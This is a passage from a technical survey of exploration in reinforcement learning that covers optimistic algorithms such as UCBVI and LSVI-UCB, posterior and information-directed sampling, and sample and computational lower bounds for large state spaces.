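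Planning backwards in this way makes the agent travel to places it knows little about. Suppose it has walked a corridor so many times that the bonuses there have almost vanished, but has never opened the door at the far end. Opening the door is worth H in its plan. Value iteration passes that value back along the corridor to the entrance, one stretch at a time, so the agent walks all the way to the door.

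Random exploration does badly on such tasks. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, used a chain of N states where the agent has N steps and earns a positive return on average only if it moves right every time. An agent that picks directions at random does this about once in 2^N episodes, or once in a billion when N is 30. UCRL2's learning time grew roughly as N⁵ in their tests, so doubling the chain's length meant about 32 times as many episodes. That is slow, but far better than exponential growth.

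The regret proof for UCBVI follows the bandit argument. As long as the optimistic values are upper bounds on the true optimal values, an episode's regret is at most the difference between the policy's predicted and true returns. Up to constants and smaller terms, this difference is the sum of the bonuses and estimation errors over the episode, each proportional to 1/√n. The agent spreads its T steps over |S||A| state-action pairs, so the sum over all episodes grows at most as √(|S||A|T), and regret grows at most as H√(|S||A|T). UCRL2's bound has |S| where this one has √|S|. Azar and colleagues obtained the improvement by bounding the error in the value of the next state, a single number, instead of the error in all |S| transition probabilities.

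A second version replaces the factor H in the main part of the bonus with the spread of the values of the possible next states. If an action can lead to several rooms worth about the same, errors in their probabilities matter little. The spread cannot be large at every step, because an agent that has just lost nearly everything it could still earn in an episode has little left to lose. Over an episode, the variances of the next-state values add up on average to the variance of the return, which is at most H², whereas treating each of the H steps as a worst case would give H³.

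The result is a regret bound of order √(H|S||A|T) + H²|S|²|A| + H√T, ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can guarantee a rate better than √(H|S||A|T), and the bound matches this rate once T is at least H³|S|³|A| and |S||A| is at least H. With 10 states, 2 actions and H = 10, T must be at least two million steps. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a matching result for tasks whose transition probabilities differ from step to step.

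However, only the rates match. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) gives a bound with explicit constants, and its second term is 616e × H²|S|²|A|L². For the same small problem at 95% confidence, that term exceeds 30 billion after 10 billion steps. The agent can lose at most 1 per step, or 10 billion in total, so the bound is still uninformative.

### Where optimism breaks

If the intervals are too narrow, exploration ends too early. Suppose a designer cuts UCB1's bonus to a tenth, and in the first two rounds arm A gives a reward and arm B doesn't, which happens 20% of the time in the running example. B's score is then 0.1 × √(2 ln t), while A's settles near 0.5. Unless A has a long run of failures near the start, the agent doesn't try B again for more than a quarter of a million rounds and loses over 25,000 in reward. With the full bonus, it would go back to B within a few rounds. A bonus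 that shrinks faster than 1/√n is even worse, because the agent may never return, as Kolter and Ng showed.

Confidence intervals that are too wide waste samples on arms that the agent could already have ruled out. When Auer and colleagues tuned UCB2 and the epsilon-greedy agent, regret grew linearly if the setting was too small, and logarithmically but with a large constant if it was too large. It is safer to err on the wide side, at least where a bad experiment loses only reward.

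Being optimistic about every state separately makes an agent too optimistic about the whole task, even when each interval is the right width. Osband and Van Roy illustrate this with a task in which the agent makes no choices. Each episode takes it to one of many states at random, half of which give a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0. With 100 states and 1,000 episodes, the agent's overall average reward is accurate to about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. But it has visited each state only about ten times, so the margin for a single state is about 1/√10, or 0.32. An optimistic agent adds 0.32 to every state, which makes its estimate for the whole task 0.32 too high. Chance errors in 100 separate estimates would mostly cancel out, but these additions are all in the same direction. The overestimate is therefore about ten times the margin that the data support, and this ratio grows as the square root of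 the number of states. In their simulations, UCRL2's estimates became far too high as the number of states grew, even when the agent was given all the transition probabilities.

UCBVI only partly avoids this. It no longer allows for separate errors in every transition probability, but it still gives each state its own bonus and propagates all the bonuses backward together. Its regret can still match the best possible rate because, in the hardest environments, the agent has to learn about every state.

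A less wasteful agent would be optimistic about the total return and leave out models in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Its set of plausible models would be shaped like an ellipse, whereas UCRL2's is a rectangle whose corners are the cases in which everything goes well at once. But finding the best model in an elliptical set may take too much computation. Osband and Van Roy point out that the equivalent search for bandits with linear rewards can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time. Optimism itself can also fail in larger problems when the agent has to generalise with an arbitrary class of functions, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*.

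## Posterior sampling and choosing actions for information

An agent can also explore by drawing one plausible environment at random and acting as if it were the true one. Researchers call this posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling when the environment is a bandit. Like planning over beliefs, it needs a prior, but it takes far less computation and doesn't require deriving an exploration bonus.

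### Thompson sampling for a bandit

Thompson's rule sets each arm's share of pulls to the probability that the arm is the best. An agent can follow this rule without calculating that probability. It draws one payoff rate for each arm from its posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw. This works because each arm has the highest draw exactly as often as the posterior says it is the best.

In the UCB1 example, arm A has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.5 over 10. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, a draw for A typically lands within 0.05 of 0.6 and a draw for B within 0.14 of 0.5. B gets the higher draw about one time in four, so Thompson sampling mixes the two arms, whereas UCB1 would pull B 48 times in a row. If B had averaged 0.5 over 100 pulls instead, it would get the higher draw about 8% of the time. Exploration fades as evidence builds up, so the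 agent needs no schedule for reducing it.

Posterior sampling attracted little attention until experiments published in 2010 and 2011 showed how well it worked. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, report that it is optimal in the long run by Lai and Robbins's standard when arms give rewards of 0 or 1. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) explains why posterior sampling and upper confidence bounds perform similarly. Regret proofs for upper-confidence-bound rules also apply to posterior sampling when regret is averaged over the prior.

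### One sampled environment per episode

Malcolm Strens extended the idea to MDPs in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband, Van Roy and Russo called it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and proved its first regret bound in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013).

At the start of each episode, PSRL draws one MDP from the posterior. The belief can be the same table of counts as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, because the counts for a state and action define a distribution over their transition probabilities. The agent then computes the best policy for the drawn MDP, follows it until the episode ends, and adds the new observations to the table. It only has to solve one known MDP per episode, while an optimistic agent may have to search a set of plausible models. If the task never restarts, the agent can use UCRL2's doubling rule to decide when to draw a new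 MDP.

The regret proof relies on the true MDP and the drawn MDP having the same probability distribution, given the data so far. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, so the proof can replace the true optimal value, which the agent cannot observe, with that of the drawn MDP. Expected regret is then the average difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the drawn MDP and what it earns in the true one. The agent can keep losing reward only if its predictions keep being wrong, and each error gives it data that correct the posterior.

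### Deep exploration

The DeepSea test problem shows why PSRL keeps one draw for the whole episode. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe an agent as a diver who starts in the top left cell of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest in the bottom right cell holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and the agent gives each a 50% chance. To open the chest, the agent has to move right N times in a row, receiving a reward of −0.01/N each time. In each cell, it has to press one of two buttons to learn which one means right.

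An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest with probability 2^−N per episode. At N = 20 that is about one in a million, and at N = 50 the agent would need about 10¹⁵ episodes on average. An agent that only exploits will probably never get there, because the chest has an expected value of zero and swimming towards it carries a penalty. An agent that also values information, but only from its next step, does little better. Once it knows the buttons in the first cell, moving right from there carries a penalty and teaches it nothing immediately, so it turns left.

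Solving the problem takes deep exploration, or following a plan over many steps to reach informative states. An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure and moves right wherever it knows how. It learns at least one new cell on the route in each episode, so it needs at most N episodes. PSRL samples a model in which the chest holds treasure in half of its episodes, so it needs at most 2N episodes in expectation.

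PSRL draws one MDP per episode, so all N choices follow the same hypothesis. If it drew a new MDP at every step, then even after learning what all the buttons do, it would draw an MDP with treasure at only half of the steps on average and turn left at the others. Its chance of opening the chest would again be 2^−N, no better than pressing buttons at random.

The agent in DeepSea starts out knowing everything except what the buttons do and what the chest contains, which makes the problem easier than most. Osband and Van Roy gave PSRL only a vague prior about transitions and rewards on a chain where only a run of correct moves earns a reward. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, where N is the chain's length, so doubling the length required about 8 times as many episodes, compared with 32 times for UCRL2. PSRL found the best policy in all ten runs at every length up to 100.

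### Sampling value functions

Sampling and solving a complete MDP is impractical when there are very many states, so randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) samples a value function instead. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), an early paper on RLSVI, argues that the method is most promising in large environments where the agent must generalise across states.

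RLSVI adds randomness to a standard method of estimating values. In the standard method, the agent records every step it takes and fits a function Q(s, a) to a target for each one, which is the reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. It begins with a horizon of one step, where the target is just the reward, and repeats the fit with a horizon one step longer each time. RLSVI adds a random number with mean zero and variance v to each recorded reward before fitting. It also draws a random starting guess for the function, which serves as a prior. The agent then uses the resulting values to choose its actions for a whole episode.

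If Q is linear in its parameters and the errors are normally distributed, fitting noisy data in this way gives an exact draw from the posterior. In the simplest case, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the averaged noise on an entry has a standard deviation of √(v/n) after n tries. With v = 1, the standard deviation is 1 after one try and 0.1 after 100. UCB1's bonus shrinks at the same 1/√n rate.

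The repeated fits pass this uncertainty back to earlier steps, much as UCBVI passes back its bonuses. If the agent in the corridor example has now opened the door once, the noise has averaged out in the corridor but not at the door. In an episode where the noise gives the door a high value, each further fit carries that value one step closer to the entrance, and the agent sets out for the door. Osband and colleagues point out that RLSVI has to reuse the same noise in every fit. With fresh noise each time, the door would look good at some horizons and bad at others, and these errors would partly cancel before they reached the entrance.

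A variant replaces the added noise with the statistical bootstrap. It samples steps from the record with replacement until it has a data set as large as the record, with some steps repeated and others missing, and then fits Q to that data set. This removes the need to choose v, and the idea extends to neural networks, as in bootstrapped DQN. But resampling cannot produce a result the agent has never seen. If arm B has failed on its only pull, its average is zero in every resampled data set, and the agent is as stuck as one that only exploits. The bootstrap therefore also needs a source of prior uncertainty.

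### The case for sampling over optimism

In the experiments that established its reputation, PSRL had much lower regret than UCRL2. RiverSwim is a chain of six states where swimming left with the current always works and earns a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. In 2013, Osband and colleagues ran both algorithms on it for 10,000 steps, restarting every 20. PSRL's regret was 69 and UCRL2's was 1,260. On random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, PSRL's lead was proportionally smaller, with a regret of 10,400 against 59,200, even though these MDPs were drawn from PSRL's prior.

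Osband and Van Roy attribute the difference to how the two methods combine uncertainties. UCRL2 is too optimistic about every state at once, whereas PSRL's draws are too high for some states and too low for others, so the errors mostly cancel. In their task with 100 states and no choices, PSRL's overall estimate is off by about 0.03, a tenth of UCRL2's overestimate. They also proved that PSRL's regret, averaged over the prior, is at most about twice the regret bound for any optimistic algorithm analyzed in the usual way, including those that would take too much computation to run.

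These results concern Bayesian regret, which is average regret over environments drawn from the prior. The bounds in the previous section hold in every environment of a given kind, however unlikely. An algorithm can have low Bayesian regret and still do badly in unlikely environments. If an environment has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, a regret of 1,000 there adds only 1 to the average.

The two kinds of bound can be far apart. For PSRL with a standard prior on transitions, Osband and Van Roy bound Bayesian regret by

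10H × √(|S||A|T ln(4|S||A|T)).

With 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of 10 steps, this bound guarantees average regret below 0.1 per step after about 490 million steps. UCRL2's worst-case bound required 130 billion steps for a problem of similar size. The Bayesian bound for RLSVI with a table grows as H√(|S||A|T). *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2020) lists an RLSVI bound, based on later worst-case analysis, that is larger by a factor of |S|H^(3/2), or about 316 in a problem of this size.

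UCRL2 was also a weak baseline. UCBVI's worst-case bound, of order √(H|S||A|T), is better than either Bayesian bound proved for PSRL in these papers. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that PSRL achieves the same rate, and their results on the chain fit the conjecture, but they did not prove it. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that one form of posterior sampling matches the worst-case guarantees of optimism for many kinds of value function, although how much computation it needs to draw its samples is unknown. The case for sampling is therefore that planning takes little computation and results are good in small problems, but the evidence does not show that sampling learns at a better rate than the best optimistic methods.

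The two approaches can also be combined. Pacchiano and colleagues add several random perturbations to the estimated model and plan with the most favourable result, which makes the agent optimistic without searching over all plausible models. In work on sampling itself, *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts PSRL to neural networks, and *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) applies sampling to a standard model-free method.

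### What sampling never tries

Suppose a bandit has 1,000 arms, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. The agent considers every arm equally likely to be the rewarding one. An extra action gives no reward but reveals which arm does. The agent should take this action first, which uses one round.

Thompson sampling never takes the extra action. In every environment the agent might sample, some arm gives a reward of 1 and the extra action gives 0, so the extra action is never the best choice. The agent therefore tries the arms one by one and needs about 500 tries on average. UCB1 and similar rules fail in the same way because they also choose only actions that might be the best.

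This happens because the agent treats the environment it sampled as the true one. Information has no value in a fully known environment, so the agent has no reason to seek it. The agent also has no reason to be cautious. In DeepSea, if it samples an environment where the chest holds treasure, it opens the chest as though a bomb were impossible. Planning over beliefs avoids both problems but usually requires too much computation.

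Russo and Van Roy give a more realistic example than an action that names the best arm. A shop shows a customer ten products at a time, and the customer belongs to one of 1,000 types, each with its own favourite kind of product. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would fill all ten places with their favourite kind. Thompson sampling therefore always shows ten products of one kind and may need 1,000 rounds to find the right kind. Showing ten different kinds at once takes at most 100 rounds, provided the customer reliably chooses and praises a product that suits them.

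### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, weighs what an action costs against what it teaches. Let π be a probability distribution over actions. Its information ratio is

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π),

where Δ(π) is the regret the agent expects in this round if it picks its action from π. The quantity g(π) is the information it expects to gain about which action is best, measured as the expected fall in the entropy of its posterior over the best action. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty in bits, and 1,000 equally likely arms have an entropy of 9.97 bits. In every round, the agent chooses the distribution with the lowest ratio.

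Pulling one of the 1,000 arms has an expected regret of 0.999. It usually rules out only that arm, so the expected gain is 0.0114 bits and the ratio is about 87. The extra action has a regret of 1 and yields all 9.97 bits, for a ratio of 0.10. Information-directed sampling therefore takes the extra action first, then always pulls the arm that gives the reward.

The ratio also bounds regret. The regret in each round is √(Ψ × g), and the expected gains over all rounds add up to at most the initial entropy. If Ψ never exceeds λ, expected regret over T rounds is therefore at most √(λ × initial entropy × T). With K actions, some distribution over them always has a ratio of at most K/2. This limit falls to 1/2 if every action reveals the rewards that all the others would have given. Thompson sampling's distribution is one of the candidates, so the lowest ratio is never above Thompson sampling's.

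The agent sometimes has to choose at random. Suppose one arm is known to pay half the time, while another pays 3/4 of the time with probability p and 1/4 of the time otherwise. If a fixed rule picks the known arm at some belief, the agent learns nothing, so its belief stays the same and it picks that arm forever. At p = 0.1, the expected regret is 0.025 for the known arm and 0.225 for the uncertain one, and the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain is lowest when the agent tries the uncertain arm with probability 12.5%. The knowledge gradient instead scores an action by how much one result would improve the next decision. One success with the uncertain arm would raise its expected payoff to only 0.375, still below the known arm's 0.5, so an agent using the knowledge gradient never tries the uncertain arm.

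It matters that g counts only information about the best action, because reducing epistemic uncertainty is worthwhile only when it could change a decision. Suppose the shop could display its whole range and let each customer pick a favourite, so that displaying everything was always best. An agent that valued all information about the customer might still hide the favourite to learn the second choice, then hide both to learn the third, although none of this could change what it should display.

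In simulations of standard bandits, information-directed sampling outperformed both Thompson sampling and upper-confidence-bound rules, including on problems where those methods are optimal in the long run. But it takes more computation, because it needs the expected regret and information gain of every action, whereas Thompson sampling needs only one draw from the posterior. Russo and Van Roy know of no efficient general way to compute these quantities. When there are finitely many hypotheses and results, the agent can calculate them by direct summation. Otherwise it may have to approximate them from posterior samples. Choosing an action is then easier, because some mixture of at most two actions always achieves the lowest ratio.

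The formula covers only the next round, which is not enough for DeepSea, where most moves towards the chest reveal nothing new once the agent knows what the buttons do. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) extends the ratio to information gained over several steps. Choosing actions to minimise the sum of these ratios is difficult because each choice affects the later ones, so the paper proposes simpler versions that the agent can optimise step by step.

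### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee for PSRL can hold even when the prior does not match the way environments arise. In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved that regret per step still goes to zero if the true environment belongs to a family with non-zero prior probability. They also found that PSRL learned RiverSwim quickly from a misspecified prior. The priors in their main simulations were weak, equivalent to about one observation of each action in each state, so a few results could outweigh them.

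The guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. The bound is the Bayesian regret divided by the family's prior probability, so a family with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a bound 1,000 times as large. Suppose arm A is known to give a reward half the time, and arm B, which the agent has never pulled, gives one 60% of the time. If the prior for B is equivalent to one success and nine failures, Thompson sampling draws a rate above 0.5 with probability (1/2)⁹, so it first tries B after about 500 rounds on average. If the prior is equivalent to one success and 99 failures, the probability is (1/2)⁹⁹ and the average wait is over 10²⁹ rounds, so in practice the agent will never try B, even though the prior does not rule out its true rate.

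Information-directed sampling is no safer, because it calculates both regret and information gain from the same posterior. In the example with the known arm, it tries the uncertain arm with probability p/(1 − 2p). If a designer sets p to one in a million but the uncertain arm is in fact better, the agent tries it about once in a million rounds.

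## Large state spaces: how many samples and how much computation

A robot that describes its situation with 100 yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. At a million steps a second, visiting each one once would take 4 × 10¹⁶ years. If an agent kept a separate count for every state and action, nearly all the counts would stay at zero, and every unvisited state would look equally uncertain. To learn anything useful, the agent has to generalise, using what happened in some states to estimate values in others. It also has to estimate its uncertainty about states it has never seen.

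In a large state space, an agent may need too many samples to identify a good policy, or it may have enough samples but need too much computing time to find one from them.

### Why some structure is necessary

Suppose a task consists of H choices among A actions, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. The agent's observations don't indicate whether its choices so far are correct. With A = 2 and H = 30, there are about a billion sequences, and the agent has to try half of them on average. No exploration method can do better, because each failure rules out only one sequence. DeepSea was easier because many routes lead to the same cell, so the agent can reuse what it learns there, whereas in this task every sequence leads to its own state.

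Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general form of this limit. The learner has a class Π of policies, such as all those that a certain neural network can represent, and must find one within ε of the best in the class. For some classes, the number of samples it needs is at least of the order of

min(A^H, |Π|, |S|A) / ε²,

even if it can try any action in any state. Three simple methods come close to the three terms: taking random actions and seeing which policies they happen to match, testing every policy separately, and keeping a table.

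Supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels from examples, needs far less data than reinforcement learning. The number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. The learner can test every rule on the same labelled example by checking what each would have predicted, whereas an episode of reinforcement learning tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions.

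### When the right features are not enough

Designers usually try to supply structure through features. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and let V\*(s) be the highest such value in state s. Suppose the designer provides a list of d numbers φ(s, a) for every state and action, and guarantees that Q\*(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ for some unknown vector θ. The agent then only has to find the d numbers in θ. In ordinary linear regression, a number of examples proportional to d would be enough to estimate them.

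Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that this guarantee is not enough in reinforcement learning. Their agent can query a simulator at any state and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Q\* is exactly linear. Some tasks still require min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) queries, where Ω(x) means growth at least proportional to x. Transitions in these tasks are deterministic, and only the reward at the last step is random.

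The proof uses the fact that a d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Each state has one action for each of these nearly perpendicular directions, and θ is one of the directions. The best action is therefore hidden among a huge number of others whose values are almost identical. At the last step, where the rewards are, the best action's advantage is exponentially small and too hard to detect through the noise. The advantage is larger at each earlier step, and by the start of the episode it is large enough to matter.

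The problem remains hard even without the tiny advantage at the last step. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) requires the best action in every state to beat the second best by at least a fixed constant. An agent without a simulator still needs 2^(c × min(d, H)) samples, for some constant c, to reliably find a policy within 0.05 of the best.

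In their construction, states and actions are both numbered from 1 to m, and one action number is secret. Taking action j normally ends the episode with probability at least 1/2 and otherwise leads to state j. The secret action always ends the episode, with a good reward. Until the last step, the other actions behave the same way whichever number is secret. The agent therefore learns the secret only if it picks that action by luck or reaches the last step. When H is 51, it reaches the last step in at most one episode in 10¹⁵. With a simulator, it could start at the last step, where the rewards are linear in the features, and find θ by ordinary regression.

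The construction needs about e^(d/288) actions, which grows exponentially with the number of features d and reaches 1,000 at nearly 2,000 features. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves that far fewer actions are enough to make planning hard. With at least min(d^(1/4), √H) actions, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially in that quantity, even with a simulator and deterministic transitions. Together with earlier results, this gives the following picture for planning with a simulator.

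| What is linear in the features | Number of actions | Do polynomially many queries suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*, with deterministic transitions and rewards | Any | Yes |
| Q\* and V\* in every state, with all features known in advance | Any | Yes |
| V\*, or both Q\* and V\* in reachable states | Fixed | Yes |
| Q\*, with deterministic transitions and random rewards | Fixed | Yes |
| Q\*, with random transitions | Fixed | Not known in 2021 |
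| V\*, Q\*, or both in reachable states | At least min(d^(1/4), √H) | No |

A polynomial bound can still allow a great many queries. For a fixed number of actions A, the bound is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is the permitted loss. With d = 10, H = 10 and δ = 0.1, (dH/δ)^A is 10⁶ for two actions and 10¹⁵ for five.

The table also shows that the number of actions matters if Q\* and V\* are linear only in reachable states, but not if they are also linear in states the agent can never reach. A robot's reachable positions often form a complicated shape, and features that are correct everywhere have to encode it. Weisz and colleagues consider this hard to achieve in practice, so it is more realistic to assume linearity only in reachable states.

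### Linear MDPs and the LSVI-UCB algorithm

Like RLSVI, most methods for large state spaces fit values backwards from the last step, using targets that include the estimated value of the next state. If we assume only that Q\* is linear, these targets may not be linear unless the later estimates are exact. The fit can then add a new error at every step, and these errors can compound.

A linear MDP avoids this by making the environment itself linear. For every state, action and next state,

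P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and R(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ,

where the agent knows φ but not μ or θ. The average value of the next state is the sum of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), which equals φ(s, a) times a fixed vector. The target is therefore linear for every value function V, including a wrong one. One way to picture a linear MDP is that each state-action pair is a blend of d basic situations, each with its own distribution of next states. An ordinary table is the special case in which every state-action pair has a feature of its own, so d = |S||A|.

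Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave the first algorithm for linear MDPs that provably needs only polynomial time and polynomially many samples without a simulator. The algorithm is called LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Before each episode, it works backwards through the steps. At each one, it fits a weight vector w to the targets from past episodes and computes

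Q(s, a) = w · φ + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), capped at H.

Here φ is short for φ(s, a), and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over the feature vectors φᵢ the agent has encountered at that step. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest Q.

The bonus follows from the error of a linear fit. Suppose that each past target equals its true average plus an error eᵢ, and let z be the sum of φᵢeᵢ. Apart from a small term due to the identity matrix, the prediction at φ is off by φᵀΛ⁻¹z. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

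√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) × √(zᵀΛ⁻¹z).

Only √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) depends on where the agent is predicting. The other factor depends on the errors in the data, and β has to be an upper limit on it. The agent computes its value function from the same data, so the limit has to hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. This raises β from roughly H√d, which would be enough if the targets used a value function chosen in advance, to c × dH × √(ln(2dT/p)), where p is the permitted probability of failure and c is a constant.

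With one feature per state-action pair, Λ stores each pair's visit count n plus one, and the bonus becomes β/√(n + 1), much like the bonuses in the tabular methods. With shared features, data from some pairs can also lower the bonus for pairs the agent has never tried. Suppose there are two features, and the agent has tried pairs with features (1, 0) 100 times and pairs with features (0, 1) 4 times. For a new pair with features (0.6, 0.8), φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is 0.36/101 + 0.64/5 = 0.132. The bonus is as large as if the agent had already tried this pair about 6.6 times. This is much closer to 4 than to 100 because the new pair has more weight on the second feature, which has little data.

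Jin and colleagues proved that with high probability regret grows at most as √(d³H³T), ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. For 100 features and 10 steps per episode, the formula gives an average regret below 0.1 per step after about 10¹¹ steps, which is still a lot but far fewer than the 10³⁰ states in the robot's table. The running time does not depend on the number of states either, but it grows in proportion to the number of actions because the agent has to compare them.

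Real environments are at best approximately linear. If the true transitions and rewards differ from a linear MDP by up to ζ, the regret bound gains a term of about ζdHT. With d = 100, H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, this term is 1 per step, which is the most reward an agent can lose in a step. At this size, the bound is therefore vacuous even if the linear model is 99.9% accurate.

### Measuring other kinds of structure

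Researchers have looked for properties broader than linearity that still keep the number of samples small. Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced one in 2017, the Bellman rank. It is defined for an agent that has a class of candidate functions for Q\*. A candidate's Bellman error is the gap between the value it gives an action and the reward plus the highest value it gives in the next state. For each step, these errors can be arranged in a table with one row for every policy the agent could follow to get there and one column for every candidate. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error on the states that the policy reaches. The Bellman rank is the rank of this table, the smallest number of rows that can produce all the others as weighted sums.

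For example, suppose a robot is in one of ten rooms and sees camera images, but only the room and the action affect what happens next. Researchers call this a block MDP. A policy affects the average error only through how often it reaches each room, so the Bellman rank is at most 10, however many images there are. In a linear MDP, the Bellman rank is at most d.

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, Olive, repeatedly picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted return and follows its policy. If the actual return matches the prediction, the agent can stop, because no remaining candidate predicts a higher return. Otherwise the candidate must have a large Bellman error at some step. The agent collects data at that step and discards every candidate with a large error on those data. A low rank limits how often this can happen, because a candidate with small errors on enough independent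 rows will also have small errors on the rest.

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension of a function class in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of points in which, at every new point, two functions in the class disagree although they nearly agree on all the earlier points. For linear functions of d features observed without noise, it is d, because two functions that agree on the earlier points can disagree at a new one only if its features are not a weighted sum of the earlier points' features. For a bandit with 1,000 arms, one of which always pays, it is 999, because an arm that pays nothing rules out only itself, so the paying arm can stay unknown until one arm is left.

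Simple neural networks can behave like that bandit. Take a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors and, for each vector v, the function max(0, v · x − 1/2), which is a single artificial neuron. Each function equals 1/2 at its own vector and 0 at all the others. The eluder dimension of this class therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Li shows, however, that a related measure for policies can be small for classes that no low-dimensional linear model represents, so sample guarantees based on eluder dimension extend beyond such models.

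Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021 to measure the difficulty of a whole class of models. It applies to a bandit, an MDP or any other interactive problem. Given a current estimate M̂ of the environment, it is

min over p, max over M of [ expected regret in M − γ × expected D²(M, M̂) ].

The agent chooses p, a probability distribution over policies, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the model M from the class. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different the observations would look under M and M̂. If the coefficient is small, the agent's observations would soon distinguish M̂ from any model in which the agent would do badly. γ sets the weight of information relative to regret. The information ratio also compares regret with information, but it divides squared regret by information and averages over a posterior.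 The decision-estimation coefficient needs no prior because it takes the worst model in the class.

Regret over T rounds is at most about T times the coefficient plus γ times the total error in estimating the model. For a bandit with K arms, the coefficient is about K/γ, and with N possible models the total estimation error is about ln N. Choosing γ to minimize this bound gives about 2√(KT ln N), which grows at the usual √T rate. The coefficient also gives lower bounds on regret, which neither the Bellman rank nor the eluder dimension does in general.

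### When the class may not contain the best policy

The guarantees so far assume that the agent's class contains the true model or value function. Agnostic policy learning drops this assumption, and the goal is only to find a policy nearly as good as the best one in a given policy class. Li characterises the difficulty of this problem by the spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in the class can together reach at a single step in any deterministic environment.

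A policy class can be infinite and still have a small spanning capacity. Suppose each policy takes a default action everywhere except in one state, which differs from policy to policy. In a deterministic environment, each policy can leave the default path only once, so together they reach at most H + 1 state-action pairs at any step. The class of all possible policies can reach as many as A^H.

If the agent can query a simulator at any state, the spanning capacity determines how many samples the worst environment requires, up to polynomial factors in the other quantities. If the agent must play each episode from the start, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee that few samples are enough. Li constructs a policy class for which the number of samples required grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity.

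An environment may be much easier than the worst case, for instance if some fixed distribution over states covers every policy in the class well. Methods that learn value functions can use this coverage if their function class is correct. Li proves that agnostic policy learning cannot, because in one such environment it needs a number of samples exponential in H, even with a simulator. Knowing the form of the value function therefore helps the agent explore as well as summarise what it has found.

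### Few samples but too much computation

If an agent considers ten possible values for each of 100 parameters, it has 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Sample bounds usually depend on the logarithm of this number, which is about 230. But Olive and similar algorithms have to find the most favourable candidate consistent with the data, and there are far too many to try one at a time.

LSVI-UCB avoids the search because it applies its bonus to each step separately. It solves one regression per step, working backward from the last, which works because every regression target in a linear MDP is linear. Without that property, the agent has to choose the parameters for all steps together so that the values at each step agree with those at the next, and it has to find the most optimistic choice that meets this condition. Osband and Van Roy's point about linear bandits was a first sign that such searches can be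 NP-hard, but it left open whether a better algorithm could avoid the search.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks with two actions, deterministic transitions, random rewards, and both Q\* and V\* linear in d features. Polynomially many samples are enough for these tasks, but they proved that no randomised algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the best in time polynomial in d unless NP = RP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP is a class that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ.

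The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reinforcement learning task. The puzzle has v true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₅ is true". At most one assignment w\* satisfies all the clauses, and finding it is hard unless NP = RP. In the task, every state corresponds to an assignment. The environment presents the first clause that the current assignment violates, and the agent flips one of its three variables. (Splitting this choice into two successive choices gives the version with two actions.) Since w\* satisfies the clause and the current assignment does not, they differ on at least one of the three variables, and flipping that variable brings the agent closer to w\*. The best policy therefore reaches w\* within v flips.

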